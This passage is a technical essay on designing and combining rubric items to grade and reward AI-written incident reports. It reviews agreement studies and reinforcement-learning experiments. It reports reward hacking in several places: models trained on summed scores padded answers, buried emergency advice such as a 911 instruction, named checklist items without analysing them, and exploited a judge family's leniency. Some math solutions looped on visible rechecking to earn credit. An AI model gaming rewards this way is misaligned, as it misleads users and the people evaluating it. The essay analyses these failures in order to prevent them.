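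The reviewers also started from a finished graph, and approving a graph is easier than drawing one. *A Tale of Two Graphs* (2026) reports an extreme case, in which five people were shown 254 marks that a judge had given to research reports, along with the judge's reasons, and asked whether each mark was reasonable. They endorsed the judge in 97.5% of their 1,270 answers. The study reports an agreement of 0.95 on Gwet's AC1, which corrects for much less chance agreement than kappa does when nearly all the answers are the same. An ordinary kappa for several raters, calculated from the published counts, is between 0.02 and 0.07. The 32 objections were spread over 29 marks, so when one person objected to a mark, the others almost always accepted it.

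The count of shared objections is more informative than either statistic. Both statistics are correct, and people disagree about which to prefer when answers are this lopsided.

Agreement on rubric items is better in mathematics, after correcting for chance. In *Step-wise Rubric Rewards for LLM Reasoning*, Xie, Zhao and colleagues (2026) compared their judge's marks with those of two of the paper's authors on 664 rubric items from 100 solutions. The judge and the authors agreed on 89.3% of the items, with a kappa of 0.76. That percentage is lower than the path reviewers', but the kappa is higher because "met" and "not met" were both common, so chance agreement was only about 55%. They agreed less often on which step of the solution an item referred to, choosing the same step 80.7% of the time. The judge was very consistent, repeating its own marks 98.3% of the time.

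Like a causal link, a mathematical step depends on what came before, but a grader can check the step by redoing the calculation. There is no such calculation for whether slow payments made checkout time out, so 0.76 is probably too high an estimate for P1 and P2.

An agreement study for the payments rubric would need plenty of reports like B, which names the database upgrade as the cause, and some that reverse a causal link, to avoid lopsided marks.

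### Yes or no, or a half mark

A grader might want to give half a mark on an item like T if a report says that a push changed some payments setting but doesn't identify the pool. *ResearchRubrics* (Sharma, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) tested how well judge models match people with and without a partial mark. Nine experts and three judge models marked research reports as satisfying, partly satisfying or not satisfying each item. To get two-level marks, the researchers counted "partly" as "not".

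The researchers measured agreement with macro-F1, the average of the F1 scores for each level. For the "satisfied" level, F1 combines the share of the judge's "satisfied" marks that people also gave with the share of people's "satisfied" marks that the judge also gave. Macro-F1 ranged from 0.72 to 0.76 with two levels and from 0.53 to 0.57 with three.

Huang, Yan and colleagues (2026), in *DRBench Pro*, a later benchmark for research reports, found the same direction on 3,695 marks:

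| Judge | Three levels | Two levels | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 0.630 | 0.865 | 0.235 |
| Qwen 3.8 Max | 0.718 | 0.840 | 0.122 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 0.806 | 0.893 | 0.087 |

Partial credit probably adds ambiguity, as Sharma and colleagues conclude, but the drop of about 20 points overstates how much. Random guessing among equally common levels gives a macro-F1 of 0.50 with two levels and 0.33 with three, so some of the drop comes from the measure itself. Both studies also got their two-level marks by merging "partly" and "not", which removes every disagreement between those levels. Neither study shows how well graders agree when they have only two choices from the start and must assign borderline reports to one of them.

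Half marks can work when graders have enough help. In *Judge's Verdict*, Han, Titericz and colleagues (2025) had three people mark each of 1,994 short answers as 0, 0.5 or 1, and the average kappa between two people was 0.80. Those graders had a reference answer and worked examples, and they had to pass a 350-task trial. For incident reports, yes-or-no marks seem safer. *Can LLM-as-a-Judge Reliably Verify Rubrics in Agentic Scenarios?* (2026) uses them because a graded scale needs its own design and much more subjective calibration. A half mark on T can become two yes-or-no items, one for the push and one for the pool limit.

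The wording of the items also affects agreement. When Sharma and colleagues added short examples to the items, two-level agreement rose by one to three points. When they had a language model expand and rephrase the items, it fell by about 20 points, from 0.76 to 0.56 for one set of reports. The rewrites probably shifted the experts' original emphasis.

Someone who checks only whether judges agree with each other could easily miss that kind of damage. In *Agreement Without Alignment* (2026), an automatic procedure for clarifying rubrics made judges agree more on a set of news summaries but brought them no closer to the human ratings. A rubric writer who asks a model to tidy up P1 should therefore test the new wording against engineers' marks.

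### What combining does to agreement

Even good agreement on single items can become poor agreement on a report. Suppose one grader marks all five payments items as met, and a second grader confirms each with a probability of 90%, independently. The chance that the second grader confirms all five is

0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9 ≈ 0.59

So the two graders give the report the same full score only 59% of the time. This is true of every scoring rule, including a plain sum. The rules differ in how much the second grader's score falls on average:

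| Scoring rule | Average loss out of 10 points |
|---|---|
| Summed | 1.0 |
| Hard gate, counting forward | 1.4 |
| All-or-nothing group of T, P1 and P2 | 2.2 |
| All-or-nothing, whole rubric | 4.1 |

Under summed scoring, each item loses a tenth of its weight on average, for a total of one point. Under whole-rubric scoring, the report loses all its points 41% of the time. The hard gate here is the more lenient of the two versions described earlier, in which P2 keeps its points whenever P1 is marked "met".

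The calculation applies to a report that deserves full marks. If a report misses three items, whole-rubric scoring gives it zero, and the second grader would pass it only by wrongly crediting all three. At the same 10% error rate, that happens in about one in 1,200 such reports. All-or-nothing verdicts can therefore look more reliable than the item marks they are based on. In *Rubrics Carry the Standard* (2026), different judge models agreed on 97.0% to 98.1% of single checks and 98.6% to 99.5% of verdicts on whole reports. High agreement on whole reports is reassuring only if enough of the reports are close to passing.

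Independence is also a strong assumption. The strict engineer in the truck study tended to be strict throughout rather than at random. If all of the second grader's misses fell on the same reports, that grader would confirm all five items 90% of the time. The average loss on a sum would still be one point, but one report in ten would lose all ten points.

A grader that is consistently stricter than people does less harm in training than in a pass-or-fail verdict. Han and colleagues illustrate this with a judge that always scores 0.3 lower than people do. Its scores correlate with human scores at 0.95, but kappa is only 0.45. GRPO subtracts the group's average score from each score, so the constant 0.3 difference cancels out. It still matters under a pass mark or an all-or-nothing rule, because the stricter grader fails more reports.

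Weights decide which disagreements count. If two graders disagree about item i in a share dᵢ of reports, and their disagreements are unrelated and equally likely to go either way, then

average squared gap between their totals = w₁²d₁ + w₂²d₂ + … + wₖ²dₖ

The average squared gap depends on the square of each item's weight, so a heavy item that people dispute can account for most of it. Suppose the graders disagree about D in 30% of reports and about each of the other items in 5%. With the weights used so far, the average squared gap is 2.1, or a typical gap of about 1.4 points out of ten, and D accounts for 57% of the squared gap. Moving two points from T to D raises the typical gap to 2.3 points and D's share to 91%. Moving D's two points to T instead lowers the typical gap only to 1.3 points, because T is then worth five points and even rare disagreements about it add a lot to the gap.

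Those disagreement rates are invented, but rates do differ between items in real data. In *Autorubric* (2026), two judges marked research reports on 931 items and agreed 78.5% of the time, with a kappa of 0.53. They disagreed on 27.9% of the items that required critical analysis and on 14% to 15% of those that required a list or more depth. In the payments rubric, D requires the most judgment and S the least.

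It makes more sense to raise agreement by making D easier to judge, without changing its weight. Moving weight from D to S would also raise agreement, but it would make the totals less useful for telling reports apart.

Experts don't agree well about weights either. *The Hitchhikers Guide to Rubric Quality Understanding and Enrichment* (2026) compared the weights in 48 expert-written rubrics with a five-person panel's ratings of how necessary each item was. The average correlation was only about 0.2, and in 10 rubrics it was negative, so the items the panel considered less necessary tended to have more weight.

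### Whether structure brings scores closer to people

The best way to test a scoring rule is to mark the items once, combine the marks in several ways, and see which totals people agree with. Huang and colleagues did this for research reports on subjects such as the temperance movement. Their items form a tree, and each item tests whether the report covers the link between one subject and the next. Three experts rated 72 reports from 1 to 10 for breadth, depth and overall quality.

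Their depth score is close to a discounted gate. Leaving aside how it averages several branches, the score for a link is

D = 0.25x + 0.75d × (0.75 + 0.25x)

where x is 1 if the report covers the link and 0 if it doesn't, and d is the score for the links beyond it. If the report skips a link, the later ones keep three-quarters of their credit. The depth scores had a rank correlation of 0.81 with the experts' ratings, and without the discount it was 0.76.

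For overall quality, the full method reached a correlation of 0.83, compared with 0.60 for a plain count of items met. Not all of that gain came from respecting the order of the links. About 80% of the items were at the farthest level of the tree, so a plain count mostly measured detail. Giving each level equal weight was enough to raise the correlation to 0.72. Each figure is the average of 12 correlations, one per subject, and each of those compares only six reports, so a difference of 0.05 could easily be noise.

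Under this formula, with the payments chain running from T through P1 to P2, report B would get 0.32 and report C, which has the trigger but no links, would get 0.25. Without the discount, B would get 0.56. So the rule that best fits these experts would narrow B's lead over C but not reverse it.

Other tests found smaller or less consistent gains from changing how marks are combined. *From Structure to Validity* (2026) kept the items and marks fixed and changed only the weights and the hierarchy, and neither change helped consistently. It concludes that the design of the items matters more than how they are combined. *Graph-Structured Rubrics* (2026) compared structured rules with a flat weighted sum of the same marks on four datasets. The structured rules matched the reference score exactly more often, by 0.4 to 5.8 percentage points, but on two of the datasets they were also more often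 off by more than one point.

No published study appears to have varied the weights or order of rubric items on incident reports and measured the effect on agreement with engineers. The truck study had engineers and incidents, but no weighted items. The studies that compare scoring rules grade essays, summaries and answers to general questions, whose claims seldom form a causal chain. An experiment on incident reports would take fairly little work, because several engineers could mark and rank the same reports once, and a program could then apply every scoring rule to their marks. The researchers would also need to specify whether the engineers were ranking the reports for use during an outage or for a later review.

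### Partial credit in human examinations

Examiners have dealt with partial credit for decades, and some of their methods carry over. In 1982, the psychometrician Geoff Masters published the *partial credit model*, which treats an item as a series of steps, each with its own difficulty:

ln(P(x) / P(x − 1)) = θ − δₓ

P(x) is the chance of scoring x on the item, θ is the person's ability and δₓ is the difficulty of going from x − 1 to x. Examiners estimate the difficulties from the answers. A later step can be easier than an earlier one, so comparing the difficulties shows whether a half mark is useful. Suppose T has a half mark for "a push changed some payments setting", and the difficulty is 1 for reaching the half mark and −1 for going from there to the full mark. The half mark is then never the most likely score, whatever the writer's ability. Nearly everyone who finds the push also finds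 the pool limit, so a yes-or-no item would lose little information.

The model needs many answers to the same question. A real incident normally has only one postmortem, but a language model can write hundreds of reports on one incident. The need for ordered levels is a harder problem. A scale that runs from the symptom through payments and the pool to the push has no natural place for report C, which names the push but skips the steps in between.

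Medical schools and licensing bodies use *key-feature* exams, which Gordon Page and Georges Bordage developed for the Medical Council of Canada. Each question presents a patient and asks only about the decisions critical to that case, especially those where candidates tend to go wrong. By that principle, S would have little or no weight. Candidates who select more answers than a question allows commonly get no credit for it, and it would be sensible to treat a report that lists every possible cause the same way.

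In 2011, Bauer, Holzer and colleagues compared partial credit with all-or-nothing marking in a related format, where medical students pick several correct answers from a list. Across six exams with 1,255 students, partial credit gave more reliable scores, meaning that students who did well on some questions were more likely to do well on the others. A computer did the marking, so the study didn't test whether two graders would agree, but it supports the view that all-or-nothing marking discards real differences between candidates.

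Mathematics and science examiners also use *error carried forward*. A student who gets the wrong value in part (a) but uses it correctly in part (b) loses marks only for part (a). This is the opposite of a hard gate. The reasoning is that a student should lose marks only once for each mistake, which is a fair argument against denying credit for P1 and P2 because of a missed T.

The examiner's practice transfers only in part, because exam marks are given for valid reasoning from a wrong value, whereas credit on an incident rubric is given for true statements. B's claim about checkout is true anyway, so it can keep its credit. But suppose B had also validly inferred that the upgrade must have slowed every other service that uses the database. An examiner would give marks for that step, even though it is false and would send an engineer who believed it looking for an outage that never happened.

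## What training experiments in other fields show about combining items

Researchers have trained models on rubric scores that combine items in several ways, using tasks in medicine, law, science, writing, mathematics and questions about images. None of these experiments used incident reports, so applying their results to the payments rubric is an inference. Unlike agreement studies, they can test what a model learns to write when the score is its reward.

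### A medical model that learned to compensate

The clearest case is *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* (September 2026), which used GRPO to train Qwen3-4B, a small open model from Alibaba, on medical questions. Each question had a checklist of roughly 30 items, and the reward was the usual weighted sum.

They then scored the answers in two ways on HealthBench, a public set of medical conversations. *Coverage* is the score on detailed items specific to each question, the kind the model trained on. *Appropriateness* is the score on separate items that practicing clinicians wrote and that were not used in training. These items measure whether the answer gets the main decision right for this person, for example whether it clearly tells someone to seek emergency care.

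| Qwen3-4B | Coverage | Appropriateness | Average length in characters |
|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained | 26.6 | 54.1 | 3,000 |
| Summed scoring | 32.1 | 26.0 | 11,700 |
| Same items in all-or-nothing groups | 33.8 | 34.9 | 10,400 |
| ProRubric, the study's own method | 35.0 | 36.8 | 9,800 |

Appropriateness fell by more than half in the summed run, though the run looked successful judged by coverage alone. The same thing happened with the larger Qwen3-8B, where appropriateness fell from 62.5 to 29.5.

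In one HealthBench case, the user writes only "My baby has a fever." The model trained on summed scores replied with 10,890 characters and failed both of the clinicians' items for that case. One item requires that the advice to seek emergency care not be so wordy that it distracts the user. In another case, the instruction to call 911 came more than 2,000 characters into the answer.

The damage also came early. When the researchers repeated the training and saved the model along the way, appropriateness fell from 55.8 to 35.9 in the first 50 of 300 steps.

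Putting the same items into all-or-nothing groups, with their wording unchanged, recovered about a third of the loss. ProRubric also has a language model rewrite each group as a short paragraph that ends by stating what would make an answer fail. For a question about neck and abdominal pain after a car accident, 32 items became four groups: recognizing an emergency, possible causes, expected tests and clear communication. An answer fails the emergency group if it presents the situation as non-urgent, no matter how many warning signs it lists.

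ProRubric reduced compensation but didn't remove it. It adds the group scores together, so the model can still gain by writing more. Its answers were more than three times as long as the untrained model's, and it still ended 17 points lower on appropriateness.

### Editing answers before any training

The researchers also found that they could predict the problem using little compute. They took the untrained model's answers to 300 medical questions, made one kind of edit at a time, and measured how the reward changed on a scale of 0 to 100.

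| Edit to the answer | Summed | All-or-nothing groups | ProRubric |
|---|---|---|---|
| Name a checklist item without analyzing it | +7.3 | −0.3 | +2.2 |
| Name only the topic | −0.4 | +0.6 | −3.8 |
| Add a needless high-risk test | +0.3 | −1.4 | −5.8 |
| Delete the key advice | −0.9 | −0.8 | −2.2 |
| Paraphrase the answer | +1.1 | +1.1 | +1.0 |

A paraphrase changes nothing that matters, so a score difference of about one point is probably noise. Deleting the key advice therefore did not measurably lower the score under summed scoring. An answer that left out the advice but named one more item would score about six points higher.

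Grouping items removed the gain from naming one, but it didn't make the key advice more valuable. One likely reason is that an answer that already fails a group has no credit left to lose there. A designer who hopes all-or-nothing scoring will protect the most important sentence should test whether it does.

The edits show what a score rewards, which isn't always what a model will learn. Here the two matched fairly well.

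### Length, weights and the judge

There is good evidence that shortening the answers doesn't help on its own, even though length is the obvious explanation. When the researchers halved the maximum answer length, the answers became 42% shorter, but appropriateness barely changed (27.1, compared with 26.0). The test is incomplete because the shorter answers were still more than twice as long as the untrained model's.

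Changing the weights didn't help either. When the researchers tripled the weight of critical items and gave formatting and duplicate items no weight, appropriateness was 25.3. Penalizing the model for drifting from its original behavior restored appropriateness to 49.3 at the strongest setting, but coverage was then only 28.4, so the model had learned little.

The size of the loss depends on the judge. Appropriateness fell by 28.1 points when scored by DeepSeek-V4-Pro, which scored both measures, but by only 8.2 points when scored by a judge from the same family as the one used in training. On the untrained model's answers, 27.5% of all the clinicians' items passed with that second judge but failed with DeepSeek. After training on summed scores, the share was about 45%. The model probably learned, in part, to write answers that judges from the training judge's family overrate.

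No physician scored these answers, but on a separate set that physicians had marked, DeepSeek agreed with them almost as closely as they agreed with one another (balanced F1 of 0.62 and 0.65). DeepSeek and GPT-5.6-luna also compared pairs of answers without a rubric. Both picked the untrained model's answers over those of the model trained on summed scores, DeepSeek in 66% of decided pairs and GPT-5.6-luna in 94%. DeepSeek picked ProRubric's answers over the untrained model's more often than not, while GPT-5.6-luna did the opposite. It's therefore unclear whether even the best of these rewards improved the answers overall.

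Two other results deserve more attention than the study gives them. First, ordinary fine-tuning, in which a model imitates example answers, reached an appropriateness of 66.3 and about the same coverage as ProRubric. Each example was the best of six candidates by rubric score, so rubric scores worked well for choosing among finished answers. But fine-tuning also lowered scores on medical exam questions by 5.7 points.

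Second, adding one item helped about as much as regrouping. To pass it, an answer had to address the question, stay in scope and suit the person asking. Adding it raised appropriateness under summed scoring from 26.0 to 34.2 without lowering coverage. The researchers don't count the item as part of their method because it covers nearly the same thing as the clinicians' items, but a company training a model to write useful reports has no reason to exclude it on those grounds. However, the judge applied the item crudely. DeepSeek reviewed a sample of the untrained model's answers that had failed it and judged 52% of the failures unwarranted.

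### Fields where the harm was smaller or absent

The researchers trained separate models for science, general dialogue and writing. To compare the fields, they scored 200 answers from each on four general items, such as whether the answer deals with the main request first and avoids needless material.

| Field | Change after summed scoring | Change after ProRubric |
|---|---|---|
| Medicine | −28.9 | −15.6 |
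| Science | −11.2 | −3.7 |
| Dialogue | −7.1 | −0.3 |
| Writing | +16.0 | +24.3 |

Writing improved under both rewards, and the researchers don't know why. In dialogue, the judges who compared answers without a rubric preferred the trained model despite its lower score, although one did so only narrowly. In science they disagreed, with DeepSeek nearly always choosing the longer, more complete answers and GPT-5.6-luna usually choosing the untrained model's shorter ones. Some of the apparent harm therefore reflects a disagreement about how much completeness is worth.

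The science rubrics are the most relevant to incident reports. Their items require things like a derivation, so an answer can't satisfy them by mentioning a term, and 195 of 300 naming edits left the reward unchanged. But correct, unrequested material still raised the reward by 10.8 points on average, so the model wrote more of it and its science answers got worse.

Science rubrics were also much shorter, with 7.5 items per question compared with 27 to 32 in the other fields. Four fields are too few to separate the effect of short rubrics from the effect of the subject. The payments rubric has five precise items, so my best guess is that it would behave more like the science rubrics than the medical ones.

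### Gates and judge error

Lv and colleagues (June 2026) tested the kind of gate that would make P1 depend on T. They trained two models with GRPO on medical, writing and legal tasks and changed only how the reward combined the items. They call their discounted gate GEAR. Every score below is an average of three runs.

| Model and benchmark | Summed | Hard gate | Discounted gate |
|---|---|---|---|
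| Qwen2.5-7B, medical | 56.7 | 54.6 | 62.9 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, writing | 74.1 | 72.5 | 79.6 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, legal | 68.4 | 65.0 | 75.2 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, average | 66.4 | 64.0 | 72.6 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, average | 66.6 | 64.1 | 73.9 |

Hard gates did worse than no gates on every benchmark and with both models. Lv and colleagues attribute this to judge error, and the payments rubric shows how that would work. Suppose every report in a GRPO group gets T, P1, P2 and S right, and half also get D, so D is the only real difference. Suppose also that the judge wrongly fails T in a random 10% of the reports.

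Under summed scoring, each mistake lowers a report's score by three points, and D accounts for about 55% of the variance in the scores. Under a hard gate that passes the loss down the whole chain, each mistake takes off seven points, and D's share falls to about 18%. GRPO then mostly reinforces reports that the judge happened to read correctly. With Lv and colleagues' formula and r at 0.5, each mistake takes off 4.5 points, and D's share is about 35%.

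On noise alone, the plain sum would be the best choice. A gate is worthwhile only if it withholds enough undeserved credit to make up for the extra noise, and the discounted gate seems to have done so. In 300 cases labeled by people, it kept 65% of the credit that dependent items deserved, compared with 23% for the hard gate. It also removed most of the credit that the sum gave to items whose prerequisites were missing. The discounted gate can also use the judge's confidence. A hard gate needs a yes or no on T, so P1 can lose all its credit when the judge is 49% sure of T.

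It matters which items are linked. With randomly rearranged links, the medical score was 55.8, slightly below the score from a plain sum. Rewording the items also helped. When the researchers wrote each prerequisite into the dependent item and then used a plain sum, Qwen2.5-7B averaged 69.9, so rewording alone provided more than half of the gain. For the payments rubric, that would mean rewriting P1 to require that the wait for connections followed from the configuration push. This is simpler than a gate and worth trying first.

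The comparison leaves out the untrained models, and its main scores come from rubrics like those used in training, so it can't show whether any of these rewards made answers less appropriate, as summed scoring did in the medical study. In a blind test, people preferred answers from models trained with the discounted gate to answers from models trained with the sum in 73% of decided pairs, but they judged how well the answers fit the rubric, not whether an expert would trust them.

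### Essential items and checks by code

Yu and colleagues used a harsher gate, in which failing one essential item sets the whole score to zero. They trained a Qwen model to answer questions about images and compared this reward with one that checked only the final answer. The untrained model averaged 73.5 on 15 benchmarks. On three sets of training questions, the answer-only reward raised the average to 76.4, 76.4 and 77.4, and the rubric reward raised it to 77.7, 78.1 and 78.2.

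These gains are consistent, but they can't be credited to the gate, because the rubric reward also added new items, rescaled the scores within each group and used code for some of the marking, and no run removed only the gate. The result shows that an essential-item gate can be part of a reward that works, at least when most of the marking is reliable.

The marking method may be the more useful part for incident reports. When an item has an exact answer, a language model extracts what the response states without seeing the correct value, and code then compares the two values. Yu and colleagues tested this on 1,000 deliberately faulty responses. Among responses that never gave a final answer, the method wrongly gave credit 11.5% of the time, compared with 15.1% when a model made the whole decision. Both methods were about equally accurate on ordinary responses, so a normal agreement study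 would not have shown the difference.

In one example, the question asked which part of a power plant turns water into steam. The response described the "main heat exchange vessel" at length but never named the boiler. The judge gave full credit, while the extractor found no answer, so the code gave no credit. A report could similarly discuss "resource constraints in the payments layer" at length without naming the connection pool. For T, code could check for the numbers 200 and 20, or for a reduction of about 90%.

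### Replacing fixed points

Two other studies change what each item contributes. In November 2026, Fan and colleagues tested rewards based on a judge's confidence instead of its yes-or-no marks. An item's raw score is positive if the judge leans toward "met", negative if it leans toward "not met", and further from zero the more confident the judge is. A high-confidence mark on a minor item can therefore outweigh low-confidence marks on several important ones.

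Suppose a judge is always sure about S, scoring it 20 if met and −20 if not, but hesitant about T and P1, scoring each 6 or −6. With equal weights, a report that meets T and P1 but misses S totals −8, while a report that meets only S totals 8. To correct this, Fan and colleagues sort all the scores for a group of answers into a low and a high cluster, take the median of each, and cap scores at those two values. Here the medians are −6 and 6, so the totals become 6 and −6, and the better report, which meets two of the three items, ranks first.

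In one experiment, Mistral-7B was trained on writing tasks with 31 or 32 rubric items each. The untrained model scored 43.3 on a writing benchmark. It scored 45.8 after training on the raw sum of the item scores, 48.5 when the scores were converted to probabilities, and 52.2 when the extremes were cut off. The three runs of each method varied by less than half a point, so the differences are probably real. However, no run used ordinary yes-or-no marks, which already limit how much one item can contribute, so the result applies to an incident rubric only if its designer wants to use the judge's confidence.

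Yazdani, Souri and colleagues (2026), in *Rubric Rewards from Item Response Theory*, drop the points altogether. Their method belongs to the same family as Masters's partial credit model. It treats the marks as evidence about one hidden quantity, the quality of the answer:

chance of meeting an item = Φ(a(z − b))

Here z is the answer's quality, b is the item's difficulty, and a, its *discrimination*, is how sharply the item separates good answers from poor ones. Φ is a curve that rises from 0 to 1 and equals one half when z equals b. A small network predicts a and b from the text of the question and the item, and updates them throughout training. The reward is the value of z that best fits all the marks, with a mild pull toward the average.

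Qwen3.5-4B met 75.1% of items across four sets of medical, science and general tasks when trained with this reward, compared with 73.4% when trained with summed points. For two other models, the differences were −0.2 and 0.1 percentage points. Each condition had only one training run, so the first model's gain could be partly luck. The answers were also shorter, which is encouraging given the medical results. Marking only the most informative items cut the number of judge requests by about half and lowered the score slightly.

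The reward ignores how important an item is, which makes the method less suited to a causal chain. Suppose S has a difficulty of −1, T has a difficulty of 1, the other three items are at 0, and all five discriminate equally. A report that misses only T then gets a z of 0.71, while one that misses only S gets 0.56, even though most engineers would much rather have the trigger (T) than the percentage of failed purchases (S). Missing an easy item is more surprising in an otherwise good report, so it counts as stronger evidence of low quality.

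The method also assumes that every item measures the same quality. Report B is good at links and bad at triggers, and report C is the reverse, so a single number describes them poorly. Yazdani and colleagues suggest using several qualities when a rubric contains explicit tradeoffs, but they didn't test this.

### Rewarding single steps

All the rewards so far give one number to the whole answer. Xie and colleagues measured how often this misdirects training in mathematics by sampling 1,000 solutions from Qwen3-8B and having each step judged separately. In solutions with the right final answer, 18.2% of the steps were wrong, and training would have reinforced them. In solutions with the wrong answer, 49.9% of the steps were correct, and training would have discouraged them.

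The method attaches each rubric item to a numbered step. For example, it compares an answer's points for step 3 with those of other answers to the same problem, and the result affects only the words in that step. A separate reward for the final answer applies to the whole solution. For report B, the step-level scoring would reinforce the paragraph about checkout's timeouts without reinforcing the one about the database upgrade.

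The method raised average accuracy on six mathematics benchmarks by 3.57 points for Qwen3-8B and 2.75 points for Qwen3-32B, compared with a rubric reward for the whole answer. On one hard exam, the share of solutions with a correct answer and no wrong steps rose from 34.5% to 46.7%.

That exam provides a second example of a model learning to collect easy points. Under the whole-answer rubric reward, 48.1% of solutions got stuck rewriting and rechecking earlier steps, because the rubric gave credit for visible checking. With rewards for single steps, the rate fell to 26.5%. But a step that exploits a rubric item still earns a bonus, and about a quarter of the solutions still got stuck this way, so Xie and colleagues' claim that their design removes the incentive to exploit the rubric seems too strong.

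Fixed headings like those in Google's template would help in applying the method to incident reports. Without them, one writer may start with the trigger and another with the failed purchases, so comparing the third paragraph of each would mean little. Omissions are harder to handle, because a report that never mentions alerts has no sentence to penalize for missing D. The method also needs a final answer that code can check, which is available in a benchmark with injected faults but often not in a real incident.

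### The evidence on all-or-nothing scoring

| For | Against |
|---|---|
| Grouping the same medical items raised appropriateness from 26.0 to 34.9. | Partial credit within ProRubric's groups did about as well as all-or-nothing marks (36.3 and 36.8). |
| With the larger Qwen3-8B, grouping recovered 11.4 of the 16.3 points that ProRubric gained over summed scoring. | A single overall rating of the original checklist also did as well (36.7). |
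| In one dialogue run, grouping raised appropriateness from 38.2 to 45.9, level with the untrained model. | In science, grouping the same items recovered only about 3 of the 11 points lost. |
| Grouping stopped rewarding answers for merely naming an item. | Making the whole rubric one group gave every answer the same reward in about two-thirds of GRPO groups. |
| | Hard gates between items did worse than summed scoring on all three benchmarks. |

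*Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* doesn't claim that all-or-nothing scoring is the better rule, and the right-hand column shows why. The rewards that helped in medicine share a different feature: the judge never marked items one at a time and added up their points.

This may also explain why strict groups helped in one study and strict gates hurt in the other. In the medical study, the judge read a group of items together and gave one verdict. Lv and colleagues' gates combined separate verdicts, so a mistake on one item could cancel correct marks on others. The two studies differ in many other ways, and nobody has tested this idea directly. If it is right, multiplying separate marks for T, P1 and P2 is the wrong way to build a strict causal group. It would be better to show the judge all three together and ask whether the explanation holds.

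A graded mark from 0 to 3 for the whole explanation might work as well as a strict one, even though people and judges agree less when partial marks are available. A reward only has to rank answers to the same prompt, so a somewhat noisy mark that varies can be more useful than a reliable one that is nearly always zero.

### Predictions for incident reports

The editing test is the easiest part of this work to copy. Starting from report A, which scores 0.8 under summed scoring, a perfect judge would produce these changes:

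| Edit to report A | Expected change | What a different result would suggest |
|---|---|---|
| List six more services as affected | 0 | A gain means that an item rewards names. |
| Describe the failed purchases again in three more paragraphs | 0 | A gain means that length sways the judge. |
| Add two rival causes without choosing one | −0.3 if T requires a most likely cause | No change means that a list can earn the trigger's points. |
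| Delete every mention of the push | −0.3 | A smaller loss means that the judge is filling in the trigger for itself. |

If the wording of P1 and P2 is as strict as it looks, a model trained on them shouldn't learn to list services. With the loose versions, such as "The report identifies payments as an affected service", it should start early, probably within the first 50 steps. An experimenter could train on both versions and count the services named in each report. If the counts rise equally, the wording isn't the cause of the listing.

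S can earn its point only once, but the medical results suggest that restatements of the symptom will still make reports longer, because extra true material gives the judge more chances to find something that meets an item. The growth should be greatest where facts are easy to find, which in the payments incident means the customer tickets and checkout's error messages. A good measure is the number of characters before the trigger. If that number and the rubric score rise together, the model is burying the trigger the way the 911 call was buried.

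Points for reporting a missing alert should be the easiest to earn, because a model trained mostly on incidents with a detection gap would probably learn to report one every time. Testing it on incidents where an alert fired promptly would reveal this habit.

The gate experiments suggest that if a language model marks T and gets about one report in ten wrong, a discounted gate should train a better model than a hard one. If code checks the trigger against the push log instead, most of the hard gate's disadvantage should disappear, and it might even train the better model.

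## What training experiments on diagnosis show

A few researchers have trained models on diagnosis, and in one of these experiments the reward includes a gate checked by code instead of a judge. In *DataTrace*, Kwok, Lin and Luo (2027) inject faults into data pipelines, the programs that turn raw records into tables and dashboards. They know which object they broke, so code can compare it with the object an agent blames. Code also compares the objects the agent opened with the path from the fault to the symptom, so the score covers the investigation, which a judge can't see from the finished report alone.

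### The same answer from two investigations

In one case, a dashboard shows daily revenue of $124 million when the correct figure is $127 million. No test fails and no error appears. A date filter in the exchange-rate table is off by one day, so the pipeline converts payments at the previous day's rates. The mistake spreads from the rates to the payments, then to the revenue table and the dashboard.

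Two agents both blame the exchange-rate table, which is correct. One inspected the rates and the payments and traced how the tables depend on each other. The other opened only the dashboard figure and a log, then guessed. Kwok and colleagues separate them by coverage:

coverage = (objects on the path that the agent inspected) / (objects on the path)

The path has three objects: the rates, the payments and the revenue table. A correct answer counts as grounded if coverage is at least half and as unsupported otherwise. The first agent's coverage is 1. The paper gives the second agent a coverage of one third, but neither thing that agent opened is on the listed path, so zero looks like the right figure. Both figures are below half, so the second agent's answer is unsupported either way.

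OpenRCA would give both agents full marks. A rubric might too, because the second agent could use the table names alone to write a convincing account of the path.

Seven commercial models named the right cause in 19.5% to 68.8% of attempts on the benchmark's fixed test, and 14.8% to 23.1% of each model's correct answers were unsupported. All 75 unsupported answers came from faults that produced an explicit failure, such as an error message. The exchange-rate case is therefore a misleading example of how this happens, because the pipeline gave wrong results without reporting a failure, and all 105 correct answers for faults of that kind were supported.

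In the usual shortcut, a column has been renamed, the build fails with an error that names the missing column, and the agent repeats it. In a pilot study, GPT-5 got every such case right, but 92% of its answers were unsupported. The paper's term "lucky guess" seems too harsh for these answers, because an error message that names the column is evidence, and a busy engineer would also go straight to it. Low coverage shows that the agent didn't trace the path, which matters if someone needs an explanation but much less if they need a fix.

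### A gate that code can check

For the main training run, Kwok and colleagues used GRPO with this reward:

reward = correct × (w₁ + w₂ × coverage) − w₃ × decoy

Here "correct" is 1 if the agent names the right cause and 0 otherwise, and "decoy" is 1 if it blames a false lead the testers planted. The paper doesn't report the three weights. If w₁ and w₂ were both 1, an agent that named the right cause would score 2 with full coverage and 1 with no coverage. An agent that inspected the whole path but blamed the payments table would score 0.

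This is a hard gate because coverage counts only when the cause is right. Hard gates did badly in the medical, writing and legal experiments, probably because judges made mistakes. Here code compares two names, which avoids that problem.

Because of the gate, the model learns little from incidents it never gets right. If all the answers in a group name the wrong cause, coverage adds nothing to any of them, and only the decoy penalty can make their rewards differ. The reward mostly trains the model to prefer some correct answers over others.

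Even that depends on which tasks are used. When the researchers chose tasks by difficulty, all 60 correct answers were grounded, so none of the 36 groups contained both grounded and unsupported correct answers. When they chose tasks on which the model often gave unsupported answers, 12 of 36 groups contained both.

### Results on the matched batch

The researchers trained Qwen3-30B in several ways and tested each version on the same held-out batch of about 500 attempts.

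| Training | Correct cause | Share of correct answers that were unsupported |
|---|---|---|
| None | 29.2% | 16.3% |
| Imitating example investigations | 17.1% | 52.1% |
| Imitation weighted by reward | 22.7% | 46.5% |
| GRPO with the gated reward | 36.7% | 5.4% |

GRPO improved both measures after only two rounds. The unsupported share fell by 10.9 points (95% interval 4.3 to 17.9), so the drop is unlikely to be due to chance.

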